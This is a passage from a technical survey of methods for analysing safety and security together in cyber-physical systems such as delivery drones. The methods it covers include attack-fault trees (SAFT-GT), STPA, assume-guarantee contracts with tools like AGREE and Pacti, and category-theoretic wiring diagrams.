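The attack adds little because the rotors are so unreliable. The paper's small combined tree includes the attack but no accidental cause of lost messages, and this omission would reduce the result to 0.78. An attack does not make a drone safer, so engineers have to check that the tree adds the attack to the accidental causes instead of replacing them with it. The researchers' software generates a larger tree that does include a poor connection as a separate cause.

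### Building the tree from a running drone

That software, SAFT-GT, builds attack-fault trees largely automatically. Pekaric and colleagues tried it on a laboratory quadcopter that runs ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. It works as follows:

1. The software records which programs are running and which messages they exchange. The quadcopter had 21 programs and 43 message channels.
2. It identifies the software libraries that these programs use, and found 265 dependencies.
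3. It searches a public database for known vulnerabilities in the libraries and turns them into attack trees. It found 77 relevant vulnerabilities, including one in a messaging library that lets an attacker flood a target with unwanted traffic.
4. It attaches the attack trees to a fault tree that a safety expert has drawn by hand. The expert marks the events that an attack could cause and states what kind of attack would be needed. Ready-made fragments, also written by hand, supply the steps in between, such as "the computer is compromised if one of its programs is".
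5. It converts the result into a dynamic fault tree, which can represent the order of events, and passes this to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm calculates the average time until the top event.

The drone's planning software can then use the result, for example to switch off a component or fly home. One hand-drawn tree, for injuries to people, grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. The average times over 100 runs, on a desktop processor from 2012, were:

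| Step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Record the message flow | 5 |
| Find the software dependencies | 274 |
| Generate the attack trees | 553 |
| Combine the trees | 10 to 22 |
| Convert the tree and calculate | 3 to 4 |

The whole process takes about 14 minutes for the largest tree. That is fast enough for a daily check against newly published vulnerabilities, which does not require the first two steps. But when the drone reconfigures its software in flight, all the steps may have to run again. At top speed, Amazon's delivery drone could fly to the edge of its range and back in about 13 minutes, so the analysis would finish after the drone had landed.

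To calculate the average time, SAFT-GT needs a rate for each attack. It takes a published estimate $p$ of the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability, assumes that this probability builds up over 30 days, and sets

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{30 \text{ days}}.$$

Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that attackers do not behave like parts that wear out, and they advise users to compare configurations and ignore the absolute times. Even a comparison needs consistent units. In the paper's excerpt from the converted tree, the rotor's probability of 0.7 has become a rate of 0.7, while the formula for attacks works in seconds. If both rates are per second, a rotor lasts 1.4 seconds on average. An attack with a 50 percent chance of happening within 30 days then changes the result by less than one part in a million, so attacks would barely affect the comparison.

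Seven experts assessed SAFT-GT in a two-hour workshop. Six rated it relevant or very relevant overall, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. All seven were researchers, mostly stronger in safety than in security. They watched presentations but did not use the software, and they answered the questions about applicability before seeing how SAFT-GT combines the trees. One expert was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks never enter a public database. The workshop therefore supports the idea behind SAFT-GT more than its usefulness in practice.

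The approach has two further limits that matter for the delivery drone. It considers only attacks that cause a failure, so it would miss someone who reads customers' addresses without disturbing the flight. It also has no explicit model of the system's state. The tree reflects which programs are running, but it does not distinguish a drone above a field from one above a road, and that difference made "land now" dangerous.

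### Which interactions can each method reveal?

Attack-fault trees can express all four interactions between safety and security. Kolb and colleagues do not rate STPA in this way, because it is a method for finding problems and not a notation for recording them, but they note that STPA-SafeSec may reveal conflicts. For a team that does not yet know what is wrong with its design, the more useful comparison is what each method can bring to light:

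| Interaction | STPA with security added | Attack-fault tree drawn by hand | SAFT-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Yes, when analysts ask how an attacker could cause an unsafe command | Only if someone thinks of the attack | Yes, for published vulnerabilities that can cause a failure in the fault tree |
| Mutual reinforcement | Sometimes, when one constraint blocks both an accident and an attack | Yes, where harm requires both a fault and an attack, so preventing either helps | Not directly, because it does not model countermeasures |
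| Antagonism | Yes, if analysts check each command against both safety and security constraints | Only if someone enters the conflict | No, because its gates cannot express that one event rules out another |
| Independence | No, because a missing scenario may be an oversight | No, because the calculation usually assumes it | No, for the same reason |

Trees that include defences are better at showing reinforcement, where one measure helps against both faults and attacks. In their satellite study, Soltani and colleagues identified one defence that helps against both a software bug and an attack. They also found that six of the 22 combinations of events they listed had no effective defence. But a defence in these trees blocks an event, whereas in the clock case the defence, dropping the link, set off the landing.

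STPA is therefore the better starting point for a conflict like the one between the drone's two rules. It depends on people who know what the authentication program does when a message looks old, and who think to ask what is under the drone at that moment. Once they find the scenario, they can add it to a tree and estimate how often it will happen.

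## What can contracts between parts guarantee?

When the team fitted the drone with a slower height sensor, they did not change the control model, which was designed on the assumption that readings were 0.05 seconds old. If the control engineer had written this assumption in a form that software can check, such as an assume-guarantee contract, the new sensor would have failed the check before the drone flew.

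### Meeting a contract and refining it

A contract is a pair $(A, G)$. The assumption $A$ is the set of runs in which the part's surroundings behave as it needs, and the guarantee $G$ is the set of runs in which the part does its job. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, treat a part $M$ as the set of runs it can produce. The part meets the contract if

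$$M \cap A \subseteq G,$$

so the guarantee has to hold in every run in which the assumption holds. In other runs the part may do anything. Suppose the laser rangefinder's contract assumes that the drone is below 100 metres and guarantees readings at most 0.05 seconds old. A rangefinder that produces nonsense at 110 metres still meets this contract.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A part that meets the first contract can then replace a part that met the second. A sensor that works up to 120 metres with readings at most 0.04 seconds old could replace the rangefinder. The camera unit could not, however light and accurate it is, because its readings are half a second old. An engineer can see this by comparing two numbers, without solving the control equations again.

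### Composition: contracts of different parts

Composition produces one contract for several connected parts. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou, 2020) illustrates this with two components. A divider receives $x$ and $y$ and returns $z$, and a source receives $u$ and supplies the divider's $x$.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
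| Divider | $y \neq 0$ | $z = x/y$ |
| Source | Nothing | $x > u$ |

The composite guarantees everything that the parts guarantee, so $x > u$ and $z = x/y$. Its assumption is the weakest condition $A$ on the surroundings for which

$$A \wedge G_{\text{source}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{divider}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \wedge G_{\text{divider}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{source}}.$$

The source's contract has no assumptions, so the second condition always holds. The first condition still requires the surroundings to ensure that $y \neq 0$, because the source's guarantee covers only $x$. If they supply $y = 0$ anyway, the usual "if-then" reading of the divider's contract permits any output, such as 25 for $3/0$.

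Connecting the parts differently changes what must be assumed about their surroundings. If the source supplied the divisor instead, with the guarantee $y > u$, the surroundings would only have to keep $u$ at zero or above, because $y$ would then always be positive.

The drone's controller assumes that readings are at most 0.05 seconds old, but the camera unit guarantees only that they are at most 0.5 seconds old. Composing their contracts leaves the controller's assumption unmet, and nothing outside the drone can satisfy it.

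### Conjunction: several views of one part

Conjunction combines contracts that different teams write for the same part. The part must meet each guarantee whenever the matching assumption holds. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit with a monitor, described from two viewpoints. The contract for normal operation assumes that the control unit has no fault and guarantees the correct output. The contract for emergencies assumes that the monitor has no fault and guarantees that a certain dangerous output never occurs. Their conjunction covers every case except a fault in both units at once.

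| | Composition | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it joins | Contracts of different parts | Contracts for different views of one part |
| Combined assumption | Whatever the parts do not already ensure for one another | At least one view's assumption holds |
| Example in the drone | Height sensor and flight controller | Timing and security requirements on the flight computer |

The locked door shows how conjunction can expose a conflict. The fire team requires the door to unlock within one second of an alarm, and the security team requires it never to unlock without a credential, such as a key card. Let $a$ mean that an alarm sounds, $r$ that the lock releases within a second, and $c$ that somebody presents a credential in time. The guarantees are

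$$a \Rightarrow r \qquad\text{and}\qquad r \Rightarrow c,$$

which together imply $a \Rightarrow c$. The door controls $r$, but it cannot make anyone present a card. When there is an alarm and no credential, it breaks the security contract if it unlocks and the fire contract if it does not.

A check that only looks for one run in which both guarantees hold would miss this conflict, since both hold on any day without an alarm. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, point out that a contract can be consistent in this sense and still be unrealisable, meaning that no component can keep it using only the inputs it receives. Engineers therefore need to check whether some door could keep the contract whatever happens around it.

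Letting the security contract assume that no alarm is sounding could repair the conflict. A door can then meet both contracts, but a burglar only has to set off the alarm to get in, so the alarm needs a security contract too.

A program can detect the conflict at design time only because both contracts mention the same lock. If the fire team had written "people can get out" and the security team "the bolt stays closed", the program would find no conflict until somebody added that people cannot get out while the bolt is closed.

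Conjunction would also reveal no fault in the drone that dropped its link and landed on a road, because its two rules were compatible. Composition could help if the landing program's contract assumed clear ground below. No other part guarantees clear ground when the link drops, so this assumption would remain for somebody to deal with.

### Contracts on an aircraft

AGREE lets engineers attach contracts to the components of a model written in the architecture language AADL. It then tries to prove each component's contract from those of its subcomponents. It can also check whether a contract is realisable, as the door example requires. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) applies AGREE to a NASA design in which four flight computers check one another. The team wrote 32 guarantees for five types of component. On a laptop, AGREE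 proved the contract of the whole flight control system in 7 seconds and that of a flight computer in 115 seconds.

One guarantee is that the average of the four signals sent to an actuator stays within fixed limits, however many computers fail. A computer that has failed sends zero, and the others multiply their commands by four divided by the number still working. If one fails and the unscaled commands are at most $h$, the average is at most

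$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{4}{3}h + 0}{4} = h.$$

The original requirement called for a certain score on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate how easy an aircraft is to fly. Backes and colleagues could not formalise a pilot's opinion, so they chose precise properties that they considered necessary for a good score. Proving these properties does not show that the aircraft would be easy to fly. Writing the requirements formally exposed clear mistakes in some of them, even before any proof.

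AGREE also assumes that all components take their steps on one shared clock, so a late sensor reading appears in the model only if somebody models the delay. It takes the contracts of the lowest-level components as true. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that engineers often check those contracts by testing or code review, and that a mistake in these checks can make the result for the whole system wrong.

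Contract-annotated models can describe large systems. *Resolute* (2014) describes such a model for a quadcopter with 35 concurrent threads, over 7,000 lines of AADL and more than 50,000 lines of C. These figures measure the size of the design, not how much of its behaviour was proved.

### Working out the contract of a missing part

When engineers have contracts for the whole system and for every part except one, an operation called the quotient gives the least demanding contract for the missing part that still makes the whole system meet its contract. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that calculates both quotients and compositions. To keep the results readable, the tool removes signals that pass only between the parts. For example, if one part outputs at most its input and the next assumes an input of at most 1, Pacti calculates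 that the input to the whole must be at most 1.

This convenience comes with restrictions. In 2024 Pacti still accepted only linear inequalities, according to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024). It also rejects the composition of two parts if each feeds the other and both make assumptions about those signals, because the reasoning would be circular. A drone's control loop can easily have this form. Despite these restrictions, *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) builds a fault diagnosis method on Pacti.

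Damera and colleagues used a quotient to specify what an AI designer should build. Their simulated warehouse robot has to drive to a dock while keeping at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. Perception, localisation (which estimates the robot's position) and the drive were fixed, and a language model had to supply the controller. The fixed parts rely on assumptions about that controller. For example, perception is accurate only if the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians (46 degrees) per second while a person is in view. In faster turns, the camera image and the laser scan don't line up.

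The contract also has to allow for what the controller cannot see. Perception may overstate the clearance to the worker by 0.30 metres, and two smaller tolerances add 0.04. The report may be 0.40 seconds old, and about 0.05 seconds pass before the next command. If the robot moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and the worker's body closes in at up to 1.5, the reported clearance must be at least

$$0.40 + 0.30 + 0.04 + (0.5 + 1.5) \times 0.45 = 1.64 \text{ metres}$$

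to ensure that the true clearance stays above 0.40.

Damera and colleagues compared this derived contract with a requirement that covered only the robot's mission and treated its neighbours as perfect. They tried 384 controller designs in 482 simulated scenarios, and counted a design as safe if it kept the system's requirement even when the neighbours did no better than their contracts promised:

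| Requirement | Designs accepted | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived contract | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Mission only | 112 | 24 | 88 |

The derived contract is strict. It must have rejected at least 12 of the 24 safe designs that the mission-only requirement accepted. When the researchers allowed perception to be slower, it rejected every design.

The language model chose one of the 88 unsafe designs in 3 of 20 repeat attempts under the mission-only requirement. The researchers tested one of these choices in 30 ordinary full simulations with the robot's actual perception, localisation and drive, and the robot never came too close to the worker. They then searched for conditions in which the neighbouring parts performed near their limits. In those conditions, the design broke the clearance rule in 6 of 22 runs and the robot came within 0.14 metres of the worker, although no neighbouring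 part had broken its contract. That failure rate applies only to those conditions.

Tests that use perfect stand-ins for neighbouring components can also miss a controller that disrupts one of those components. One controller passed all the mission-only tests even though it turned at 1.2 radians per second before docking, and localisation assumed at most 1.0. In all nine full simulations, the robot reported that it had docked when it was 0.26 metres away, although the limit was 0.10 metres. The derived contract had ruled this controller out. More generally, *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) lists as an open question whether established methods of testing single properties can be soundly extended to contracts.

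The experiment provides less evidence about language models. None of the controllers that the 27-billion-parameter model wrote passed the tests, so it ended up choosing from the researchers' menu. It also chose a safe design when given the neighbours' limits in plain English. Telling the designer about the neighbours may therefore matter more than the notation, although software can recalculate a formal contract whenever a neighbour changes.

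### Proving decisions under assumptions about perception

A contract can also separate what a drone decides from what it perceives. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, study machines in which a separate program, called a rational agent, makes the high-level choices. The agent stores "beliefs", its current information about the world, along with goals and plans. To prove that nothing bad ever happens, written $\Box\neg\text{bad}$, engineers would need a model of the world. Dennis and colleagues prove a statement about the agent instead:

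$$\Box\, B\, \neg\text{bad},$$

where $\Box$ means "at all times" and $B$ means "the agent believes". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

The first step is to work out which perceptions can reach the agent, and the second is to try every combination of them with a model checker. Suppose the drone's agent receives three yes-or-no reports: whether the link is lost, whether the battery is low, and whether there is a road below. That gives eight combinations at each step. If no sequence of reports leads the agent to order a landing while it believes there is a road below, the proof holds regardless of how accurate the camera is.

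To conclude that the drone never lands on a road, the engineers must also assume, for instance, that perception reports every road before the drone starts to descend. They also need the control system to carry out the agent's commands. Dennis and colleagues want such assumptions written as explicit logical statements, since a detailed simulation of the world can hide them from users. They apply the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and adaptive cruise control. When the drone makes a bad landing, investigators can then ask whether the agent chose badly or had false beliefs.

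### When a part can only promise a probability

No camera program can guarantee that it recognises every road or pedestrian. Engineers can measure how often it does, so Incer and colleagues wrote a contract in terms of the true positive rate, the proportion of pedestrians that a car's camera software recognises as pedestrians. At a distance $d$ from a crossing, between 1 and 10 units, their example requires the car to behave safely towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$. The controller guarantees a probability of at least $1.58\,p - 0.622$ if the true positive rate $p$ is at least 0.6. The camera software therefore needs

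$$1.58\,p - 0.622 \ge 0.99(1 - 0.1d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge 1.02 - 0.063d.$$

At a distance of 1, the rate has to be about 96 percent. At a distance of 10, the formula gives 39 percent, so the controller's own minimum of 60 percent applies. The numbers are illustrative, and at a distance of 10 the contract requires a safety probability of zero, which any system would meet.

The calculation gives the camera's developers a definite target, but meeting it on test pictures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the streets may differ from the pictures. The model also treats detections as independent, with the same error rates each time, whereas a camera that misses a pedestrian against a low sun will probably miss the same person again a moment later.

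Combining contracts also gives weaker guarantees when each part meets its contract only with some probability. If a safe landing needs two parts, and each breaks its contract in at most 1 percent of flights, then one or both fail in at most 2 percent of flights, whether or not the failures are related. With 50 such parts, the bound is 50 percent, which is too high to be useful. If either of two parts alone can prevent an accident, the contracts still support a bound no lower than 1 percent, unless engineers can show that the parts fail independently.

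### Effects that no contract mentions

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) argues that incomplete descriptions of how a part will be used cause failures that repeatedly force manufacturers and suppliers to redo design work. These descriptions typically omit failure modes and interference through shared resources. The paper argues that contracts help because engineers have to state their assumptions, and that this alone exposes some incompatibilities early. But engineers cannot write down dependencies they do not know about.

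Contracts can easily omit physical effects because an interface usually lists messages. If the drone's battery can overheat the rangefinder beside it, contracts about signals have no variable for temperature. Engineers could add one. If the battery's contract then guaranteed a surface below 50°C and the rangefinder's assumed one below 45°C, composing the contracts would reveal the mismatch. The warehouse robot's turning limit successfully accounts for a physical effect on perception by expressing it as a number that a controller can follow.

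Shared computing time needs similar treatment, because one program can slow another without sending it a message. Benveniste and colleagues develop a separate kind of contract for scheduling and apply it to car software. They call the theory subtle because time and processors affect the whole system, so one part's share depends on what all the others use.

A contract can state the wrong bound even for a dependence that everyone knows about. Before judging any design, Damera and colleagues ran the warehouse robot to check whether its fixed parts met their contracts. They had to change four bounds and repair the perception software. For example, the robot's heading estimate was as accurate as promised only at rest, because it lagged by up to 13 degrees during a turn. Similarly, some requirements for the debris-grasping arm that Farrell and colleagues describe appeared to hold in simulation,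 but tests on a physical arm exposed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

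## Can category theory connect the model views?

Software can catch a mismatch between two contracts if both include the same quantity, such as the age of the drone's height readings. But that number comes from the architecture view, and someone has to copy it into the control view by hand. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose connecting the views with category theory, which studies things through their relationships. They use one diagram of an aircraft for its architecture, behaviour and requirements, with fixed rules for moving between them.

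### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow $f$ goes from $X$ to $Y$ and an arrow $g$ goes from $Y$ to $Z$, they combine into a single arrow from $X$ to $Z$, the composite $g \circ f$. In a chain of three arrows, combining the first two first gives the same result as combining the last two first. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged.

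In the drone, the objects could be kinds of data and the arrows could be steps that turn one kind into another. The camera turns the scene below into an image ($f$), and a program turns the image into a height ($g$). Together, the two steps turn the scene into a height ($g \circ f$).

A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves this structure. It sends objects to objects, arrows to arrows and identities to identities, and it satisfies

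$$F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f).$$

For example, $F$ could assign to each step the time it takes. The times form a category with a single object, where each number is an arrow and arrows are combined by addition. If the camera takes 0.3 seconds and the program takes 0.2, the chain takes 0.5, and an engineer can add up the delays in any longer chain in the same way. But if both steps compete for one processor, the chain might take 0.8 seconds. The equation then fails and $F$ is not a functor. Anyone who proposes a functor between two views therefore has to show that it is one, and it may fail to be one because of a physical fact that neither view contains.

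### Empty boxes and wires

A wiring diagram is a set of boxes joined by wires, much like the block diagrams engineers draw. Bakirtzis and colleagues treat these diagrams as a category. Each object is an empty box with a list of its inputs and outputs, and each arrow is a way to wire inner boxes together inside an outer one.

The example is a small fixed-wing aircraft with three inner boxes. A flap on the tail, called the elevator, controls the aircraft's pitch, which is the angle of its nose above or below the horizontal.

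| Box | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Actual pitch $s$, outside conditions $e$ | Estimated pitch $s'$ |
| Controller | Estimated pitch $s'$, desired pitch $d$ | Elevator command $c$ |
| Dynamics | Elevator command $c$ | Actual pitch $s$ |

Two functions describe the wiring:

$$f_{\text{in}}(s', c, s, e, d) = (s, e, s', d, c), \qquad f_{\text{out}}(s', c, s) = s.$$

The function $f_{\text{in}}$ fills the five inner inputs in order, so the sensor receives $s$ and $e$, the controller receives $s'$ and $d$, and the dynamics box receives $c$. The function $f_{\text{out}}$ selects the pitch as the output of the whole aircraft.

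This diagram is the architecture view, and engineers can refine it by drawing another diagram inside any of its boxes. Bakirtzis and colleagues replace the sensor with two motion sensors and a processor, and the controller with a processor and the small motors that move the control surfaces. Inside the dynamics box they put the ailerons, rudder, throttle and elevator, all connected to the airframe. Combining the arrows gives the same ten-part diagram whichever box the engineers refine first.

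All the ways to build a given box also form a category, which represents the designer's options. In *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, Bakirtzis, Vasilakopoulou and Fleming (2021) give the example of choosing between a microcontroller and a programmable chip for the flight controller. The category contains both options but does not rank them.

### Filling the boxes with equations

Bakirtzis and colleagues fill the boxes with an algebra. In this theory, an algebra is a functor that assigns to each box the collection of systems that fit in it, and to each wiring diagram a rule for combining the systems in the inner boxes into one system in the outer box.

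For linear systems, the rule is a short calculation. Put all the stored numbers of the inner boxes into one list $x$, their inputs into $u$ and their outputs into $y$. At each step the boxes follow

$$x_{\text{next}} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx.$$

The wiring supplies the inner inputs from the inner outputs and from the inputs $v$ of the whole aircraft, so $u = Wy + Vv$. Substitution gives

$$x_{\text{next}} = (A + BWC)\,x + BVv.$$

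The term $BWC$ is the feedback, which carries the outputs ($C$) along the wires ($W$) and back into the boxes ($B$). Once the boxes are filled, the wiring completely determines the composite.

To apply this, the three researchers start from known equations for an aircraft's pitch:

$$\begin{aligned} \dot a &= -0.313\,a + 56.7\,q + 0.232\,\delta, \\ \dot q &= -0.0139\,a - 0.426\,q + 0.0203\,\delta, \\ \dot\theta &= 56.7\,q. \end{aligned}$$

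Here $a$ is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, $q$ the pitch rate, $\theta$ the pitch and $\delta$ the elevator angle. The sensor and the controller have two state variables each, one for each input, and the dynamics box has three, so the whole aircraft has $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$. (In the conference paper, the sensor and controller had one each, for a total of five, so this number is partly a modelling choice.)

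For the last three variables, the wiring gives an equation of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot a \\ \dot q \\ \dot\theta \end{pmatrix} = A_D\begin{pmatrix} a \\ q \\ \theta \end{pmatrix} + B_D\,c.$$

If the controller's output $c$ is the elevator angle $\delta$, this has to match the known equations. $A_D$ must contain the coefficients of $a$, $q$ and $\theta$ in those equations, and $B_D$ the coefficients of $\delta$. The dynamics box outputs only the pitch, so $C_D = (0\;\;0\;\;1)$. The sensor and the controller remain undetermined because many sensors and controllers fit.

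This result is modest, because the known equations already describe how an airframe responds to its elevator, which is what the dynamics box represents. The calculation is more useful in the other direction, when engineers know the parts and want to describe the whole system.

### Two errors that the wiring does not reveal

The equations come from an online control tutorial, in which a dot means a rate of change. Bakirtzis and colleagues use the same symbol for the value at the next time step. This changes the meaning of the last equation, $\dot\theta = 56.7\,q$. If the aircraft stops rotating, $q$ is zero. The pitch then stays constant under the tutorial's reading, but jumps to zero at the next step under the other. The matrices are the same either way, so the confusion is not visible in the algebra and does not affect the conclusion about the dynamics box.

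To show a complete calculation, the researchers also choose a sensor and a controller that each add their two inputs, so $s' = s + e$ and $c = s' + d$. In the pitch equations, a larger elevator angle eventually raises the nose, so this controller responds to a raised nose by raising it further. If we read the equations as rates of change and let the sensor and controller act instantly, a pitch error ends up doubling about every 1.4 seconds.

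Nobody intended this controller to fly an aircraft, but it shows that the wiring rule only produces the equations of the whole system. The equations are correct, but someone still has to analyse them to find out that the aircraft is unstable. In the conference paper, Bakirtzis and colleagues write that their results show category theory is useful for finding consistency errors early in design. In the aircraft example, they find no such error, and they overlook the confusion between rates and next values.

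### Contracts on the same wires

The same diagram can also hold contracts. Here a contract is the set of input and output combinations that a box may show. If the contracts of the sensor, controller and dynamics box are $R_L$, $R_C$ and $R_D$, the contract of the whole aircraft contains every $(e, d, s)$ for which some $s'$ and $c$ exist with

$$(s, e, s') \in R_L, \qquad (s', d, c) \in R_C, \qquad (c, s) \in R_D.$$

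In other words, the whole may show a combination if some values on the inner wires would satisfy all three boxes. The rule differs from the usual way of composing assume-guarantee contracts:

| | Usual assume-guarantee rule | Wiring diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Which wires can join | Those whose variables have the same name | Any whose types match |
| Signals between the parts | Stay visible in the combined contract | Disappear from it |
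| Order of the parts | Makes no difference | Matters, because outputs lead to inputs |

For the source ($x > u$) and the divider ($z = x/y$), the usual rule keeps $x$ in the result. With wiring diagrams, an engineer who sets $u = 3$ and $y = 2$ learns only that $z > 1.5$, which is all anyone outside can observe.

Matching types instead of names makes it easier to rearrange parts, but it can also allow mistakes. In the aircraft's contract, $e$ is an air speed of up to 100 km/h. The illustrative sensor adds this speed to a pitch angle in degrees, and the wiring allows it because both are real numbers. Designers could prevent this by giving speeds and angles different types.

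A more serious consequence of the word "some" in the rule is that the contract for the whole may not show that one box can send another a value it does not accept. Bakirtzis and colleagues require the aircraft's pitch to stay within 35 degrees of level. They put this limit on the output of the dynamics box and let the sensor accept any pitch. If they had limited the sensor's input instead, the contract for the whole would have been the same, but the dynamics box could have sent a pitch of 40 degrees to a sensor that does not accept it. They acknowledge that the algebra describes what people can observe while the system runs, and that the designer has to make sure the system runs.

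For the delivery drone, this could hide the problem with the slow sensor. Suppose the wire from the sensor also carries the age of each reading. The controller accepts ages up to 0.05 seconds, and a camera unit produces ages between 0.03 and 0.5 seconds. The ranges overlap, so the combined contract is not empty and does not reveal the mismatch. The pair would fail the usual assume-guarantee rule, because the camera unit may deliver a reading that is too old.

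### A certificate for the wiring

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, bring the stricter check into wiring diagrams. They start with Moore machines, which store a state $s$ and produce an output $v(s)$ that depends only on that state. An input $i$ changes the state to $u(s, i)$. Let $\varphi$ mean that the state is safe, $\alpha$ that the input meets its assumption, and $\gamma$ that the output meets its guarantee. A machine earns its certificate if

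$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

The wiring also needs a certificate. It must show that the guarantees of the inner boxes, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every inner box's assumption and the guarantee of the whole.

Suppose a drone at height $h$ receives a target height $t$ and moves halfway towards it at each step, so its next height is $(h + t)/2$. A state is safe if $h$ is at most 120 metres. If $h$ and $t$ are both at most 120, the next height is too, so the drone can guarantee a height of at most 120 on the assumption that no target exceeds 120. A route planner that guarantees targets of at most 120 metres passes the wiring check. A planner that guarantees only targets of at most 150 fails, even though most of its targets may be acceptable.

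The planner may use the drone's height to choose the next target, which creates a loop. The reasoning still works, because the outputs depend on stored states. If all states are safe now, the outputs meet their guarantees, so the inputs meet their assumptions and the next states are safe. Abadi and Lamport's requirement that a guarantee outlast its assumption by one step has the same effect.

Capucci and Myers extend the method to random processes and ordinary differential equations. For differential equations, they use Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its intended state, to show that disturbances of limited size cannot drive it arbitrarily far away. They develop the algebra and leave practical software for later.

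### From behaviour to contracts

So far, the diagram can hold behaviour or contracts, but the views are not connected until there is a map from one to the other. Bakirtzis and colleagues sketch such a map, which takes each behaviour to the tightest contract that the behaviour meets. If we call the map $K$, it has to satisfy

$$K(\text{behaviours wired together}) = \text{contracts } K \text{ wired together}$$

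for every wiring diagram.

For example, one box doubles its input and the next triples it. Wired together, they multiply by six, so their tightest joint contract is the set of pairs $(x, 6x)$. Their separate contracts are the sets of pairs $(x, 2x)$ and $(y, 3y)$, and wiring these together also gives $(x, 6x)$.

When the equation holds, engineers can check the requirements of a design without first working out its full behaviour. They can even combine contracts for parts whose behaviours are of different kinds and have no common algebra. In practice, contracts are usually looser than the tightest possible ones, because engineers often write them before the parts exist. The combined contract then still covers everything the system does, but also allows things the system would never do.

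### Attackers who learn from responses

In a 2021 dissertation, Bakirtzis applies the same theory to security, dividing an attack into learning about a system and hijacking it. The part about learning relies on the Yoneda lemma, a central theorem of category theory, which implies that an object's relationships with all the other objects in its category determine it, apart from differences that don't affect those relationships.

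An attacker who cannot open a drone can still test it and observe how it responds. In the dissertation's model, the attacker compares the responses with those of systems they already know, and learns what is inside if they match. Hijacking then means changing the system so that the whole behaves differently. Since attacks and contracts refer to the same boxes and wires, a security team could in principle show the safety team which requirement a hijacked part would break.

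The lemma concerns the complete set of relationships, whereas a real attacker can run only some tests. Several systems may fit the results, and the attacker may not need to tell them apart. The attacker who used an invalid message to force the delivery drone to land only had to know how the drone reacts to a bad signature.

### What AlgebraicSystems promised

In 2021, Bakirtzis and colleagues worked out their theory with pen and paper and noted that wiring diagrams had little tool support. A year later, Bakirtzis and Topcu proposed implementing the theory in AlgebraicSystems, software written in the programming language Julia. Users would not need to know category theory. The software would warn them when models did not fit together and let tools for different kinds of model exchange results. The plan covered contracts, automatic controller design, models of decisions with uncertain outcomes,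 and "shields" that block a controller's unsafe choices.

The two-page proposal contains no experiment or worked example. It cites AlgebraicContracts.jl, a software package for contracts, so at least some code existed. It also promises that connecting the models and tools would produce assurance cases for safety and security, but an assurance case also needs evidence about the real machine, which connecting models cannot supply.

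Bakirtzis and Topcu write that in their approach "verification is not about prediction but rather abstracting and refining structure". This is narrower than the usual meaning of verification and fits awkwardly with their aim of combating emergence, which is a failure of prediction. Well-organised models make prediction easier, but somebody still has to predict behaviour such as that of the aircraft whose controller keeps raising its nose.

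### What a functor can still hide

A functor preserves structure, but that does not prevent surprises, as Adam and Dahleh's theory of generative effects shows. A category can have systems as its objects, and an arrow from one system to another if the first is a subsystem of the second. A functor between categories of this kind only has to preserve the subsystem relation, and every veil does so by definition.

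The list of failed parts is therefore a functor. Yet two such lists, joined together, predicted the loss of the drone's cooling fan but not of its flight computer. To avoid missing such failures, a view has to satisfy the stronger equation that $K$ satisfies, in which observing the joined system gives the same result as joining the observations. Trying to prove that equation would help engineers, because a failed proof could lead them to the rule their list left out.

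Even when the equation holds, it covers only what the views contain. The drone's laser rangefinder and its camera unit both meet the contract "the reading is between 0 and 120 metres". The combined contract is the same with either sensor, although the drone flies steadily with one and swings up and down with the other. The calculation is correct, but it misses this difference because the contract does not cover timing.

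The 2021 theory leaves out such delays in feedback loops because Bakirtzis and colleagues treat behaviour as if it were observed instantaneously. They name time as a subject for further work. Engineers can add a fixed delay by hand. If the model advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, they can represent a sensor whose readings are half a second old by storing its last ten readings as state variables, and the equations for the whole system will then show the growing swings. But the engineers have to know that the delay has changed, and nobody had told the drone's control team.

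Some interactions have no wire in the diagram. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, list as a basic idea of the field that a system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface. A battery that heats the rangefinder beside it breaks this rule unless the diagram has a wire for heat, and two programs that compete for a processor break it unless the diagram shows the processor. Libkind and Myers also accept that the behaviour of the parts does not always determine that of the whole. They suggest deriving what one can from the parts and studying how the behaviour of the whole differs.

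### Checking consistency without categories

Engineers can also compare views without category theory. In *Basic Problems in Multi-View Modeling* (2014), Reineke and Tripakis define a set of views as consistent if at least one possible system, which they call a witness, would produce all of them.

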